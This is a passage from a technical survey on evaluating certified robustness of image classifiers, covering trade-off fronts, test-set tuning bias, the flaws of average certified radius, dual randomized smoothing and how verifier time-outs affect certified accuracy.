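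The choice of verifier can reverse such a comparison. Using MN-BaB at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 64.4% of images for their MTL-IBP network and 56.0% for the IBP network. Using interval bounds alone, they certified only 0.6% and 54.2%, respectively, so a plot based on those bounds would show IBP far ahead.

Kaulen and colleagues criticise the benchmark for tuning towards one trade-off. Mao and colleagues did aim for the highest certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. In the table, only IBP's new result dominates its old one. The other three methods gained certified accuracy but lost clean accuracy, so we cannot tell from these numbers alone whether they were tuned better or only moved along the same front. Mao and colleagues also plotted trade-off curves for SABR and MTL-IBP at this radius, but their main results give one operating point per method.

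### Searching for whole fronts

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) searched for each method's whole trade-off front. They varied the trade-off settings together with more than ten others, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the radius used in training.

Trying every combination of settings would be impossible, so the search used Bayesian optimisation. After each training run, a statistical model predicts the clean and certified accuracy of untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then trains a network with the settings predicted to improve the front most.

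Hypervolume measures improvement in a front. For two measures, it is the area under the front. In the five-point example, P covers a rectangle of 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.320. Q adds 0.76 × 0.12, S adds 0.70 × 0.04 and T adds 0.64 × 0.01, for a total of 0.446. R adds nothing. A new network with 78% clean and 48% certified accuracy would add 0.0016 to the area.

For each method and benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues ran three searches of 100 networks each and merged the results. The main benchmarks were CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at 1/255. They set minimum accuracies to steer the searches away from extreme trade-offs. At 2/255, for example, a network needed at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy.

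Running a full verifier on every network would have taken too much computation, so the search used quick verifiers. Only networks on the resulting front were then run through α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If several networks had almost identical results, only one received this full check.

This shortcut may have missed good networks. Kaulen and colleagues compared how the networks ranked under quick and full verification, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.76, but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it was 0.33. If the quick verifiers ranked a good network too low, it might never have been verified with α,β-CROWN, so the true MTL-IBP front could be higher than the measured one.

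### Which method leads where

The table gives three networks from each CIFAR-10 front: the one with the highest clean accuracy, one from the middle and the one with the highest certified accuracy. Each pair lists clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in percent.

| Radius | Method | Highest clean | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 75.3 / 54.3 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
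| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 79.5 / 54.1 | 77.7 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 83.1 / 60.0 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.5 / 62.8 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 79.1 / 64.6 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 62.2 / 28.3 | 56.9 / 32.8 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.4 / 28.7 | 55.1 / 33.8 | 49.7 / 34.8 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 59.1 / 28.7 | 58.1 / 31.6 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.8 / 32.6 | 55.0 / 34.7 | 51.9 / 35.7 |

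At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP have networks on the combined front. SABR leads at high clean accuracy, where its middle network dominates the most accurate MTL-IBP network. Near 80% clean accuracy, the two methods are practically equal, and CROWN-IBP is about ten points behind in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, only 0.12 points above SABR.

At a radius of 8/255, all four methods contribute to the front. The older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, lead at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP lead at high certified accuracy. The differences are small. Near 55% clean accuracy, CROWN-IBP reaches 33.8% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 34.7% and SABR 35.0%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

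The search may have missed part of SABR's front at this radius. It only tried λ up to 0.5, and the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy used that value. Mao and colleagues had found λ = 0.7 best, with a slightly higher certified accuracy of 35.3% and a clean accuracy of 52.7%.

On Tiny ImageNet, SABR again leads at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. SABR reaches 42.1% clean and 27.4% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches 39.8% and 30.7%. In the original papers, MTL-IBP was well ahead on both measures, with 37.6% clean and 26.1% certified accuracy against SABR's 28.9% and 20.5%. Much of that gap came from poor tuning of SABR.

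Thorough tuning also improved older results on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, SABR gained 2.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of certified accuracy over the results in its original paper. Kaulen and colleagues' table shows CROWN-IBP rising from 71.5% to 76.8% clean accuracy and from 54.0% to 59.9% certified accuracy. They report a gain of nearly six points in clean accuracy, but in their table the gain nearer six points is in certified accuracy. The original CROWN-IBP result came from a different network architecture, which may explain part of the improvement. But Mao and colleagues tested CROWN-IBP with the standard architecture, and a network on the new front beats their result by 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy.

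One likely reason is that the earlier grid was too narrow. Mao and colleagues never gave the ordinary loss more than 30% of the weight. In the new search, all the CROWN-IBP networks in the table for 2/255 began training with at least 85% of the weight on the ordinary loss, and the weight gradually shifted towards the verified loss.

Small differences between fronts may still be due to chance. The search trained each configuration only once, so a network could reach the front through a lucky random seed. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations with three seeds, some dominated others. The researchers treat differences of up to 0.5 points from earlier results as insignificant. By that standard, MTL-IBP's lead of 0.12 points at 2/255 is insignificant, but its lead in certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet exceeds the threshold.

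### The effect of tuning on test images

Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, a practice they describe as common in this field and clearly problematic. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for validation, and evaluated the selected networks on the test images. The fronts tuned on test images dominated the validation-tuned fronts for all four methods at 2/255, and did so almost everywhere at 8/255.

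The selection bias described earlier would produce this pattern. With 300 networks and 10,000 test images, it could raise a certified accuracy near 64% by up to about 1.4 points. Setting aside a fifth of the images also leaves only 40,000 for training, so some of the gap may come from having less data unless researchers retrain the selected networks on all 50,000.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. The effect on rankings is less clear. The bias might largely cancel out if every method were tuned equally on the test images. But when researchers tune a new method on the test images and copy older results from the literature, the new method gains an advantage, because the bias grows with the number of settings tried.

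### Computing cost

Finding and verifying a front takes a lot of computing time. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the search took 237 hours on one GPU. Verification took another 1,311 hours, because the front contained ten networks and each network took an average of 47 seconds per image on the 10,000 test images.

Reducing the verifier's limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut those 1,311 hours to 208, and cut SABR's time from 1,585 hours to 227. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give a factor of six or seven. Certified accuracies were slightly lower with the shorter limit, but mostly the same networks stayed on the front. Shortening the search was riskier. Fifty networks per run usually gave a good approximation, but the last 25 of the 100 still increased the area under the CROWN-IBP front by 2.9% at 2/255.

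Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that only well-funded groups can afford such comparisons, but point out that their search used about as many training runs as the earlier grid search. Shorter verification time limits help on CIFAR-10, where verification takes the most time, but much less on Tiny ImageNet, where the MTL-IBP search took 1,577 hours and verification only 208. Searching for all four fronts on that dataset took about 5,400 hours, or 225 days on a single GPU.

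In a smaller experiment, Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP networks at 20 values of α and left all other settings at their published values. The full search produced a comparable front at 8/255 and a somewhat better one than this at 2/255. Twenty networks may therefore be enough for a useful front if somebody has already found good values for the other settings. Developers of a new method won't have those values, but they could still save work by reusing published fronts for older methods if they keep the same network, data and verifier.

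The objection is a good reason to accept smaller searches, as long as researchers report how many networks they trained for each method. It does not justify going back to a single operating point. SABR's results on Tiny ImageNet show that a single point can make a method look much worse than it is.

### Merging both measures into one score

A single score would make ranking easier. Nurlanov and colleagues proposed one in 2023 together with ACERT, the training method that adapts its intervals to each image. Their accuracy-robustness trade-off (ART) score is the geometric mean of clean accuracy and average certified radius:

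ART = √(clean accuracy × average certified radius).

Here the average radius is a percentage of the largest radius considered. A geometric mean has the advantage that changing the unit of the radius multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Nurlanov and colleagues used ART to select a model from a trade-off curve and also published the curves.

These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with a largest radius of 8.8/255.

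| Method | κ | Clean accuracy | Average radius | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastIBP | 0 | 48.9% | 41.2% | 44.9 |
| SABR | 0 | 52.4% | 42.5% | 47.1 |
| FastIBP | 0.8 | 62.8% | 40.7% | 50.5 |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.6% | 41.2% | 51.6 |

ACERT has the highest ART score. SABR ranks third on ART but has the largest average radius, so someone who cares mainly about radius would choose SABR. The comparison favours FastIBP and ACERT, because Nurlanov and colleagues tuned κ to maximise ART for those two methods but used an existing network for SABR.

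Every combined score implies a rate at which one measure can be traded for the other. Under ART, a network with 90% clean accuracy and an average radius of 40% ties with one at 60% on both, although few users would consider them equally good. Adding clean and certified accuracy, as De Palma and colleagues did for tuning, gives a point of either the same weight. In the five-point example, Q has the highest sum, but S scores highest if certified accuracy counts double. A user who needs at least 78% clean accuracy must choose P, which has the lowest sum of the five.

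Some points on a front can never have the highest weighted sum of clean and certified accuracy. Suppose three networks have clean and certified accuracies of 80% and 40%, 70% and 48%, and 60% and 60%. None dominates another, but one of the outer two always has a higher weighted sum than the middle one. The middle network is still the best choice for a user who needs at least 70% clean accuracy.

Hypervolume scores a whole front instead of one network, but it loses information about which method is best at a given clean accuracy. At 8/255, using the quick verifiers, IBP had the largest area at 0.213, followed by CROWN-IBP at 0.207, MTL-IBP at 0.203 and SABR at 0.194. IBP's front extends further towards high clean accuracy, which adds to its area. For users who want the highest certified accuracy at 55% clean accuracy, SABR and MTL-IBP are stronger candidates, but a ranking by hypervolume would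 still put IBP first.

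## Average radii and best-of-settings curves

Research on randomized smoothing often ranks methods by the average certified radius (ACR) alone, which counts misclassified inputs as having radius zero. In the opening ten-input example, the radii of the eight correctly labelled inputs add up to 5.0, so the ACR is 0.5. This is also the area under the certified accuracy curve. Doubling the radius of input J, which is already the most robust, would add 0.14 to the ACR. Correcting both misclassified inputs and giving each a radius of 0.1 would add only 0.02.

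### How a constant classifier can win

Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR if the certification procedure draws enough noisy copies of each input. Its votes are always unanimous, and the radius for a unanimous vote grows without limit as the number of copies increases. On a test set with K equally common classes, the constant classifier is right on 1/K of the inputs, so its ACR is the radius for a unanimous vote divided by K.

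Their example has two balanced classes, σ = 1 and a 0.1% chance of error per certificate. One classifier always gives the same answer. The other labels every input correctly and assigns 90% of each input's noisy copies to the right class. The last row extends the calculation to 100,000 copies, the usual number in research.

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% of votes correct |
|---|---|---|
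| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes at 100 copies and again at 200, although neither classifier has changed. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead, even though its clean accuracy is 50% and the other classifier's is 100%. More copies can never raise the other classifier's radii above Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

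With ten classes, a constant classifier needs far more copies. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, its ACR is only 0.38 with 100,000 copies, and matching the highest value in the study, 0.844, would take more than 10¹⁷ copies. But raising σ also increases its ACR, without requiring more copies, because noise cannot change a constant answer. At σ = 2.5, its ACR would be 0.95 with the same 100,000 copies. Comparing ACR across noise levels is therefore unreliable even with the usual number of copies.

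### Why easy inputs dominate

The second fault affects useful classifiers too. The certified radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) rises slowly when the vote is close and very steeply when it is nearly unanimous. With σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0 by correcting nine copies in every thousand on an image the classifier already handles well. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on another image adds the same 0.7 but turns a complete failure into a correct and fairly stable prediction.

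The slope of the certified radius with respect to p_A is about 2.5σ just above p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and 297σ at 0.999. Below 0.5 the slope is zero, because an input contributes nothing to ACR until the correct class gets more than half the votes. Raising the correct class's vote share on a hard input therefore leaves ACR unchanged if the share stays below 0.5.

Training methods do not maximise ACR directly, so this weakness may not have affected them, but Sun and colleagues looked for signs that it had. The table shows three CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS is the method from *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers*, and the third network comes from a scheme that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit ACR.

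| Training | ACR | r = 0 (clean) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Easy-input scheme | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

CAT-RS has an ACR about a third higher than simple Gaussian training, but it misclassifies about 640 more of the 10,000 test images and certifies slightly fewer images at r = 0.25. It certifies far more at higher radii, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. They object that ACR makes a trade-off between small and large radii look like a pure gain.

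They also measured how strongly each image affects the network's parameters during training, using the size of its gradient. On average, images with p_A above one half had gradients 0.45 times as large as the others under Gaussian training and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS. However, a higher ratio does not always come with a higher ACR. Consistency training has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv, a method that trains on adversarial examples (0.78 against 1.00), yet a higher ACR.

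### A record from neglecting hard images

If ACR mainly measures performance on easy inputs, a training scheme that deliberately neglects hard ones should do well. Sun and colleagues built one by changing Gaussian training in three ways:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data, the program permanently discards training images with an estimated p_A below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5.
2. It then shows the network images with large estimated radii more often than the rest. With the 16 noisy copies used for this estimate, the easiest images appear about 1.6 times as often as the hardest remaining ones.
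3. It alters the random noise, without changing its ℓ2 norm, until the network makes a mistake. Easy images then continue to provide useful training examples.

The scheme discarded 9% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0, but still had the highest ACR of the seven methods at all three noise levels. Its lead over CAT-RS was only 0.002 at σ = 0.25 and 0.003 at σ = 0.5, close to the variation between training runs. The lead was clear at σ = 1.0, where the scheme reached 0.844 and CAT-RS 0.815. On ImageNet, the scheme achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training.

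Most of the loss in clean accuracy came from altering the noise, not from discarding hard images. At σ = 0.25, the first two changes together raised certified accuracy at r = 0.5 from 50.0% to 54.6% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.1% against 81.3% for Gaussian training, so they were an improvement at matched clean accuracy. Adding the altered noise raised certified accuracy at r = 0.5 to 59.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 76.6%. The experiment therefore shows that a record ACR does not require robustness on hard inputs, but it does not show that every part of the scheme merely inflates ACR.

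In practice, a system with a high ACR may never learn to handle certain inputs. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that consistently fails on some difficult faces. In a summary for general readers, they warn that such failures could make these systems unfair.

Researchers have nevertheless used ACR to judge progress. Sun and colleagues surveyed thirteen papers, ten of which modified the base model and claimed state-of-the-art results. Eight of those ten reported ACR, and seven based their claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

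### Matching does not remove the bias

Matching clean accuracy fixes how many inputs have a positive radius, but not how robustness is spread among them. Suppose two classifiers with σ = 1 each label 80 of 100 images correctly. The first has p_A = 0.9 on all 80, so every radius is 1.28 and the ACR is 1.03. The second has p_A = 0.9999 on 30 images and 0.51 on the other 50. Its ACR is higher, at 1.13, although it certifies only 30% of the images at r = 0.5, compared with 80% for the first.

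Real networks can differ in a similar way. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which attacks the smoothed classifier during training and adds noise to the resulting adversarial examples. Two of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks have the same clean accuracy but different noise levels.

| Radius | Certified accuracy, first network (σ = 0.25) | Certified accuracy, second network (σ = 0.5) |
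|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 61% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 46% | 41% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 35% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 22% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 17% |

Because certified accuracy never rises with the radius, these figures bound the area under each curve. The ACR is at most about 0.54 for the first network and at least about 0.61 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The first is still the better choice for a user who expects perturbations of up to 0.75. The second network's advantage comes from the easiest third of the images, which it certifies at a radius of 1 or more. The same caution applies to the matched comparison by Nandi and colleagues, which ranks methods by ACR at each of the seven clean accuracies.

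### Reporting the distribution of p_A

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which appeared after the criticism by Sun and colleagues, still uses ACR, but to estimate how much radius a given model loses when it takes fewer noisy copies. It writes the average as

ACR = ∫ R(p) · q(p) dp, from p = 0.5 to p = 1,

where R(p) is the certified radius at p_A = p, and q(p) describes how common each value of p_A is across the test set. The radius function depends on the number of copies and the permitted chance of error. The distribution q belongs to the model, the noise level and the data.

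Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of p_A, the share of an input's noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly, instead of the average certified radius. For each p between 0.5 and 1, researchers would report the share of test inputs with p_A of at least p. One model would rank above another only if its share is higher at every p.

This rule avoids the reversals in the two-class example. The constant classifier's share is 50% at every p, while the other classifier's is 100% up to p = 0.9 and zero above it. The two lines cross, so neither classifier ranks above the other, whatever the number of copies.

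The distribution also lets a user calculate certified accuracy for a smaller sampling budget without running the network again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 noisy copies per image, and a 1% chance of error is acceptable. With σ = 1, an exact certificate at r = 0.5 would require p_A of at least 0.69, but the safety margin needed with so few copies raises the requirement to 0.81. Under the easy-input scheme, 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images meet this requirement, compared with 36.5% certified at the same radius with 100,000 copies. Researchers can also recover the distribution from a published certified accuracy curve.

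This strict criterion leaves many pairs of models unranked. On CIFAR-10, CAT-RS ranks above consistency training at σ = 0.25 and above SmoothMix at σ = 0.5. However, Gaussian training has the highest share for p from 0.5 to about 0.65 at all three noise levels, so none of the six newer methods ranks above it, even though all have a higher ACR.

The distribution is also unsuitable for directly comparing networks at different noise levels, because the same p_A gives a larger radius at a higher σ. Comparing them requires converting the values back into radii.

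### Choosing the best setting at each radius

For comparisons with a fixed number of noisy copies, Sun and colleagues recommend a best-of-settings curve, which shows the highest certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. The table shows one for their three CIFAR-10 networks with Gaussian training.

| Radius | Best certified accuracy | Noise level of that network | Clean accuracy of that network |
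|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 0.25 | 81.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 0.25 | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 0.25 | 81.3% |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 0.5 | 68.7% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 1.0 | 51.5% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 1.0 | 51.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 1.0 | 51.5% |

The first two columns alone don't show that the 81.3% clean accuracy and the 23.8% certified accuracy at r = 1 come from different networks. The network with 81.3% clean accuracy certifies no images at that radius, and the one that certifies 23.8% has a clean accuracy of 51.5%.

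The curve is still the right summary for a user who knows the radius in advance. If a system must withstand perturbations of up to 0.5, its developers can train a network for that radius, and results at other radii hardly matter. Papers on training for a verifier also train a separate network for each radius. The curve also prevents a poor choice of σ from making a method look weak. At σ = 0.5, Gaussian training is slightly ahead of CAT-RS at r = 0.25. When each method uses its best noise level, CAT-RS leads at that radius, by 68.1% to 66.7%, and at every larger radius in the published results.

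A developer who must release one model without knowing how large the perturbations will be cannot use the curve in this way. The curve also compares networks with different clean accuracies. At r = 0.5, the best CAT-RS network certifies more images than the best Gaussian network (58.8% versus 50.0%) but has lower clean accuracy (76.3% versus 81.3%).

Salman and colleagues had already used such a curve in 2019, calling it the "upper envelope". They handled the problem well by plotting one representative network for each noise level alongside the envelope and listing the clean accuracy for each best result in an appendix. Some of their CIFAR-10 figures follow, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

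| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% / 61% | 85% / 73% |
| 0.75 | 66% / 32% | 75% / 48% |
| 1.25 | 47% / 17% | 53% / 33% |
| 2.0 | 47% / 7% | 44% / 18% |

At the first three radii, the SmoothAdv network has higher clean and certified accuracy, so matching is unnecessary. At r = 2.0, its clean accuracy is three points lower and its certified accuracy is 11 points higher. Readers need the clean accuracies to tell these cases apart.

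The selection bias described earlier also favours the newer curve, because Salman and colleagues describe a grid of 640 combinations of noise level, attack and other settings, whereas the earlier results come from four noise levels. With 10,000 test images, picking the luckiest of 640 equally good networks could add at most about 1.5 points. The gaps between the two curves are 11 to 16 points, so luck explains little of them, though the extra tuning may explain more.

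At large radii, results also need to be compared with the 10% that a constant classifier scores on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues' best network reaches 7% at r = 2.0. At least three of the SmoothAdv training runs appear to have collapsed into constant classifiers, since each scores the same 9% or 10% at every radius its noise level could certify. A program that took the maximum at each radius could select one of these failed runs.

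### One classifier with several noise levels

A single classifier could approach the best-of-settings curve if it chose a suitable noise level for each image, but an attacker can influence that choice. Suppose a rule picks σ = 0.25 for an image and the certificate gives a radius of 0.5. The attacker moves the image by 0.3, and the rule now picks σ = 1.0. The certificate covers only the vote at σ = 0.25, so the new vote may produce a different class. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises this concern about several earlier methods, because the smoothing proof requires the same noise distribution at the original and perturbed inputs.

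Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve the problem by certifying the choice of noise level as well. A first smoothed classifier selects σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and its own certificate gives a radius R₁ within which the selection cannot change. A second smoothed classifier uses the selected σ to classify the image, with a certified radius R₂. Within the smaller of the two radii, both the noise level and the class stay the same, so

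radius = min(R₁, R₂).

The proof requires σ to be constant only within this distance of the image. Both certificates come from random samples, so their chances of error add up, but allowing for this reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 in one example with 100,000 copies.

To train the selector, Sun, Mao and Vechev find the noise level that gives each training image its largest certified radius, and use that level as the correct answer. Their base classifier first removes noise from each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In some experiments they also fine-tune the classifier on the selected noise levels. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies. Multiscale, an earlier method, uses the largest noise level that can certify an image.

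| Method | Noise levels | r = 0 (clean) | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed noise | 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Fixed noise | 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 68.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 70.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
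| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 76.5 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Dual | 0.25, 0.5 | 78.4 | 48.4 | 25.9 | 11.6 | 0 |

The fine-tuned dual classifier combines a clean accuracy near 70% with certificates at r = 2.0, which no fixed noise level does. But the ordinary classifier at σ = 0.5 scores higher at r = 0, 0.5 and 1.0, without fine-tuning. The dual classifier's 6.7% at r = 2.0 is also of doubtful value, because a constant classifier would score higher.

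The ImageNet results are more convincing. The fine-tuned dual classifier has a clean accuracy of 74.0% and certifies 48.0% of images at r = 1.0 and 17.0% at r = 2.0. The classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 has almost the same clean accuracy, 74.4%, and certifies 52.4% at r = 1.0 and 0% at r = 2.0. Choosing the dual classifier therefore lowers the share of certified images by 4.4 percentage points at r = 1.0 and raises it by 17 points at r = 2.0.

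Sun, Mao and Vechev report that dual smoothing improves on Multiscale's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These relative gains equal 6.1, 5.7 and 3.4 percentage points, but Multiscale's clean accuracy is six points higher. The list of noise levels also affects the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. With only 0.25 and 0.5 on the list, dual smoothing has slightly higher clean accuracy than Multiscale and certifies more images at each radius in the table up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning. Multiscale might also improve with the shorter list, so a fair test would try the same lists for both methods.

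A perfect selector could do better than the best-of-settings curve because different noise levels succeed on different images. At each radius, it would certify every image that at least one level can certify. The actual selector certifies only 45.3% of images at r = 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best fixed level. It sometimes picks a poor noise level, and even a good choice helps little if a small perturbation can change it. The same framework can also select among separately trained networks, which would combine the models behind a best-of-settings curve into one classifier.

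Certifying an image with dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds on one GPU, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Multiscale took 20.2 seconds on average and up to 42.2 seconds for images that needed all three noise levels. Training the dual system on CIFAR-10 took about 19.5 GPU-hours. On ImageNet, just finding the best noise level for the training images took 42 hours on 128 GPUs.

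## Yes-or-no certificates on a radius axis

A verifier tests one chosen radius at a time, so each round of queries gives a single point on the certified accuracy curve. Researchers can plot these points beside other methods' full curves, but they must be careful when joining the points or converting radii to another norm.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

Suppose a network has a single input x, and the correct class leads the other class by

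margin(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

ReLU, a standard neuron function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The test input is x = 0, and the prediction stays correct while the margin is positive. The two ReLU terms sum to the absolute value of x, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 1.5.

At a radius of 1, x lies between −1 and 1, and each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting each term's largest value gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, which doesn't show that the margin is positive. The bound is too low because the two terms can't both equal 1 for the same x. Splitting the problem into x ≥ 0 and x < 0 raises the bound to 0.5, because one of the terms is zero in each case.

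| Chosen radius | Bound before splitting | Bound after splitting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | not needed | proved |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | proved |
| 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | refuted by x = 2 |

α,β-CROWN starts with tighter bounds, which enclose each ReLU between straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The upper bounds on the two terms are then (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, which add up to 1 for every x. This gives a margin of at least 0.5 without any splitting.

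In larger networks, the straight lines usually leave a gap, so the program has to split neurons into cases. It splits only unstable neurons, whose inputs could be either positive or negative within the chosen radius. Splitting all of them makes the bounds exact, but 20 unstable neurons can produce more than a million cases.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made this search much faster. Earlier straight-line bounds could not use the condition that a split adds, such as x ≥ 0, so many verifiers solved a slow optimisation problem for each case. Beta-CROWN adds an adjustable penalty, β, for each condition. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the program can stop tightening the bound after a few steps without risking a false proof. A graphics processor can evaluate thousands of cases at once (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded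 Data Parallelism*, 2026).

On 100 queries for a small CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues' verifier examined an average of 208,000 cases in 118 seconds, while an older verifier examined about 1,000 in 2,368 seconds. With a one-hour limit per query, the new verifier timed out on 3% of queries and the old one on 36%.

A verifier tests one radius at a time because its bounds depend on the radius. In the example, the upper line is (z + 1)/2 at a radius of 1 but (z + 2)/2 at a radius of 2, because z has a wider range. A larger radius can also make more neurons unstable. The verifier therefore has to compute new bounds, and often make new splits, for each larger radius.

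### Refuted images and time-outs

α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier, which means that with unlimited time it would either prove or refute robustness for every image. In practice it returns "unknown" when it reaches its time limit, as *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes.

If a verifier refutes robustness for an image at one radius, no sound verifier can certify that image at that radius or any larger one. An "unknown" image may still be robust, and a longer run might prove it. Both outcomes lower certified accuracy equally, so it is a lower bound on the share of images that the network classifies correctly and robustly. Adding the share of unknown images gives an upper bound.

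The trial by Ladner and colleagues included networks of two widths. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in percent, with the upper bound added.

| ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Unknown | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |

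At 2/255, the standard network has almost six points more certified accuracy, so it is the better choice for anyone who needs a proof today. But the wide network could be more robust, because more than twice as many of its queries timed out. The plotted points alone do not show whether widening the network made it less robust or only harder to verify.

The undecided share can be even larger for networks that were not trained for verification. Wang and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 200 images at 2/255. Their verifier certified 46.5% of the images, while an attack left 65.0% correctly classified, so 18.5% remained undecided. Three other verifiers certified between 21.5% and 38.0% for the same network at the same radius.

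Some studies leave unknown results out of their statistics. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searches for small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, excludes queries that time out after 45 seconds. Between 1% and 5% of queries timed out in its main experiments, so excluding them has little effect there. But for the wide network at 2/255, leaving out time-outs would raise certified accuracy from the 60.3% that the verifier proved to 70.4%. Certified accuracy should therefore count unknown images as failures.

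Rounding errors can make even a refutation doubtful if the perturbed input lies very close to the decision boundary. Earlier editions of the international verification competition accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions. Ladner and colleagues point out that the rules could then accept both one program's proof of robustness and another's refutation of it. The 2026 rules require the perturbed input to lie strictly within the allowed region, and the organisers recompute the network's output with one fixed program.

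### Drawing a curve from a few tested radii

A proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, so we can draw some conclusions about the rest of the curve from a few tested points. Suppose a verifier tests a network at radii of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Radius | Certified | Unknown | Refuted or misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 15% | 45% |

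At a radius of 0.15, the certified accuracy is 40%, because a proof at 0.2 also holds at 0.15. A straight line between the two tested points would overstate this as 60%, adding 20 percentage points that no proof supports. The true share of robust images at 0.15 could be anywhere from 40% to 84%.

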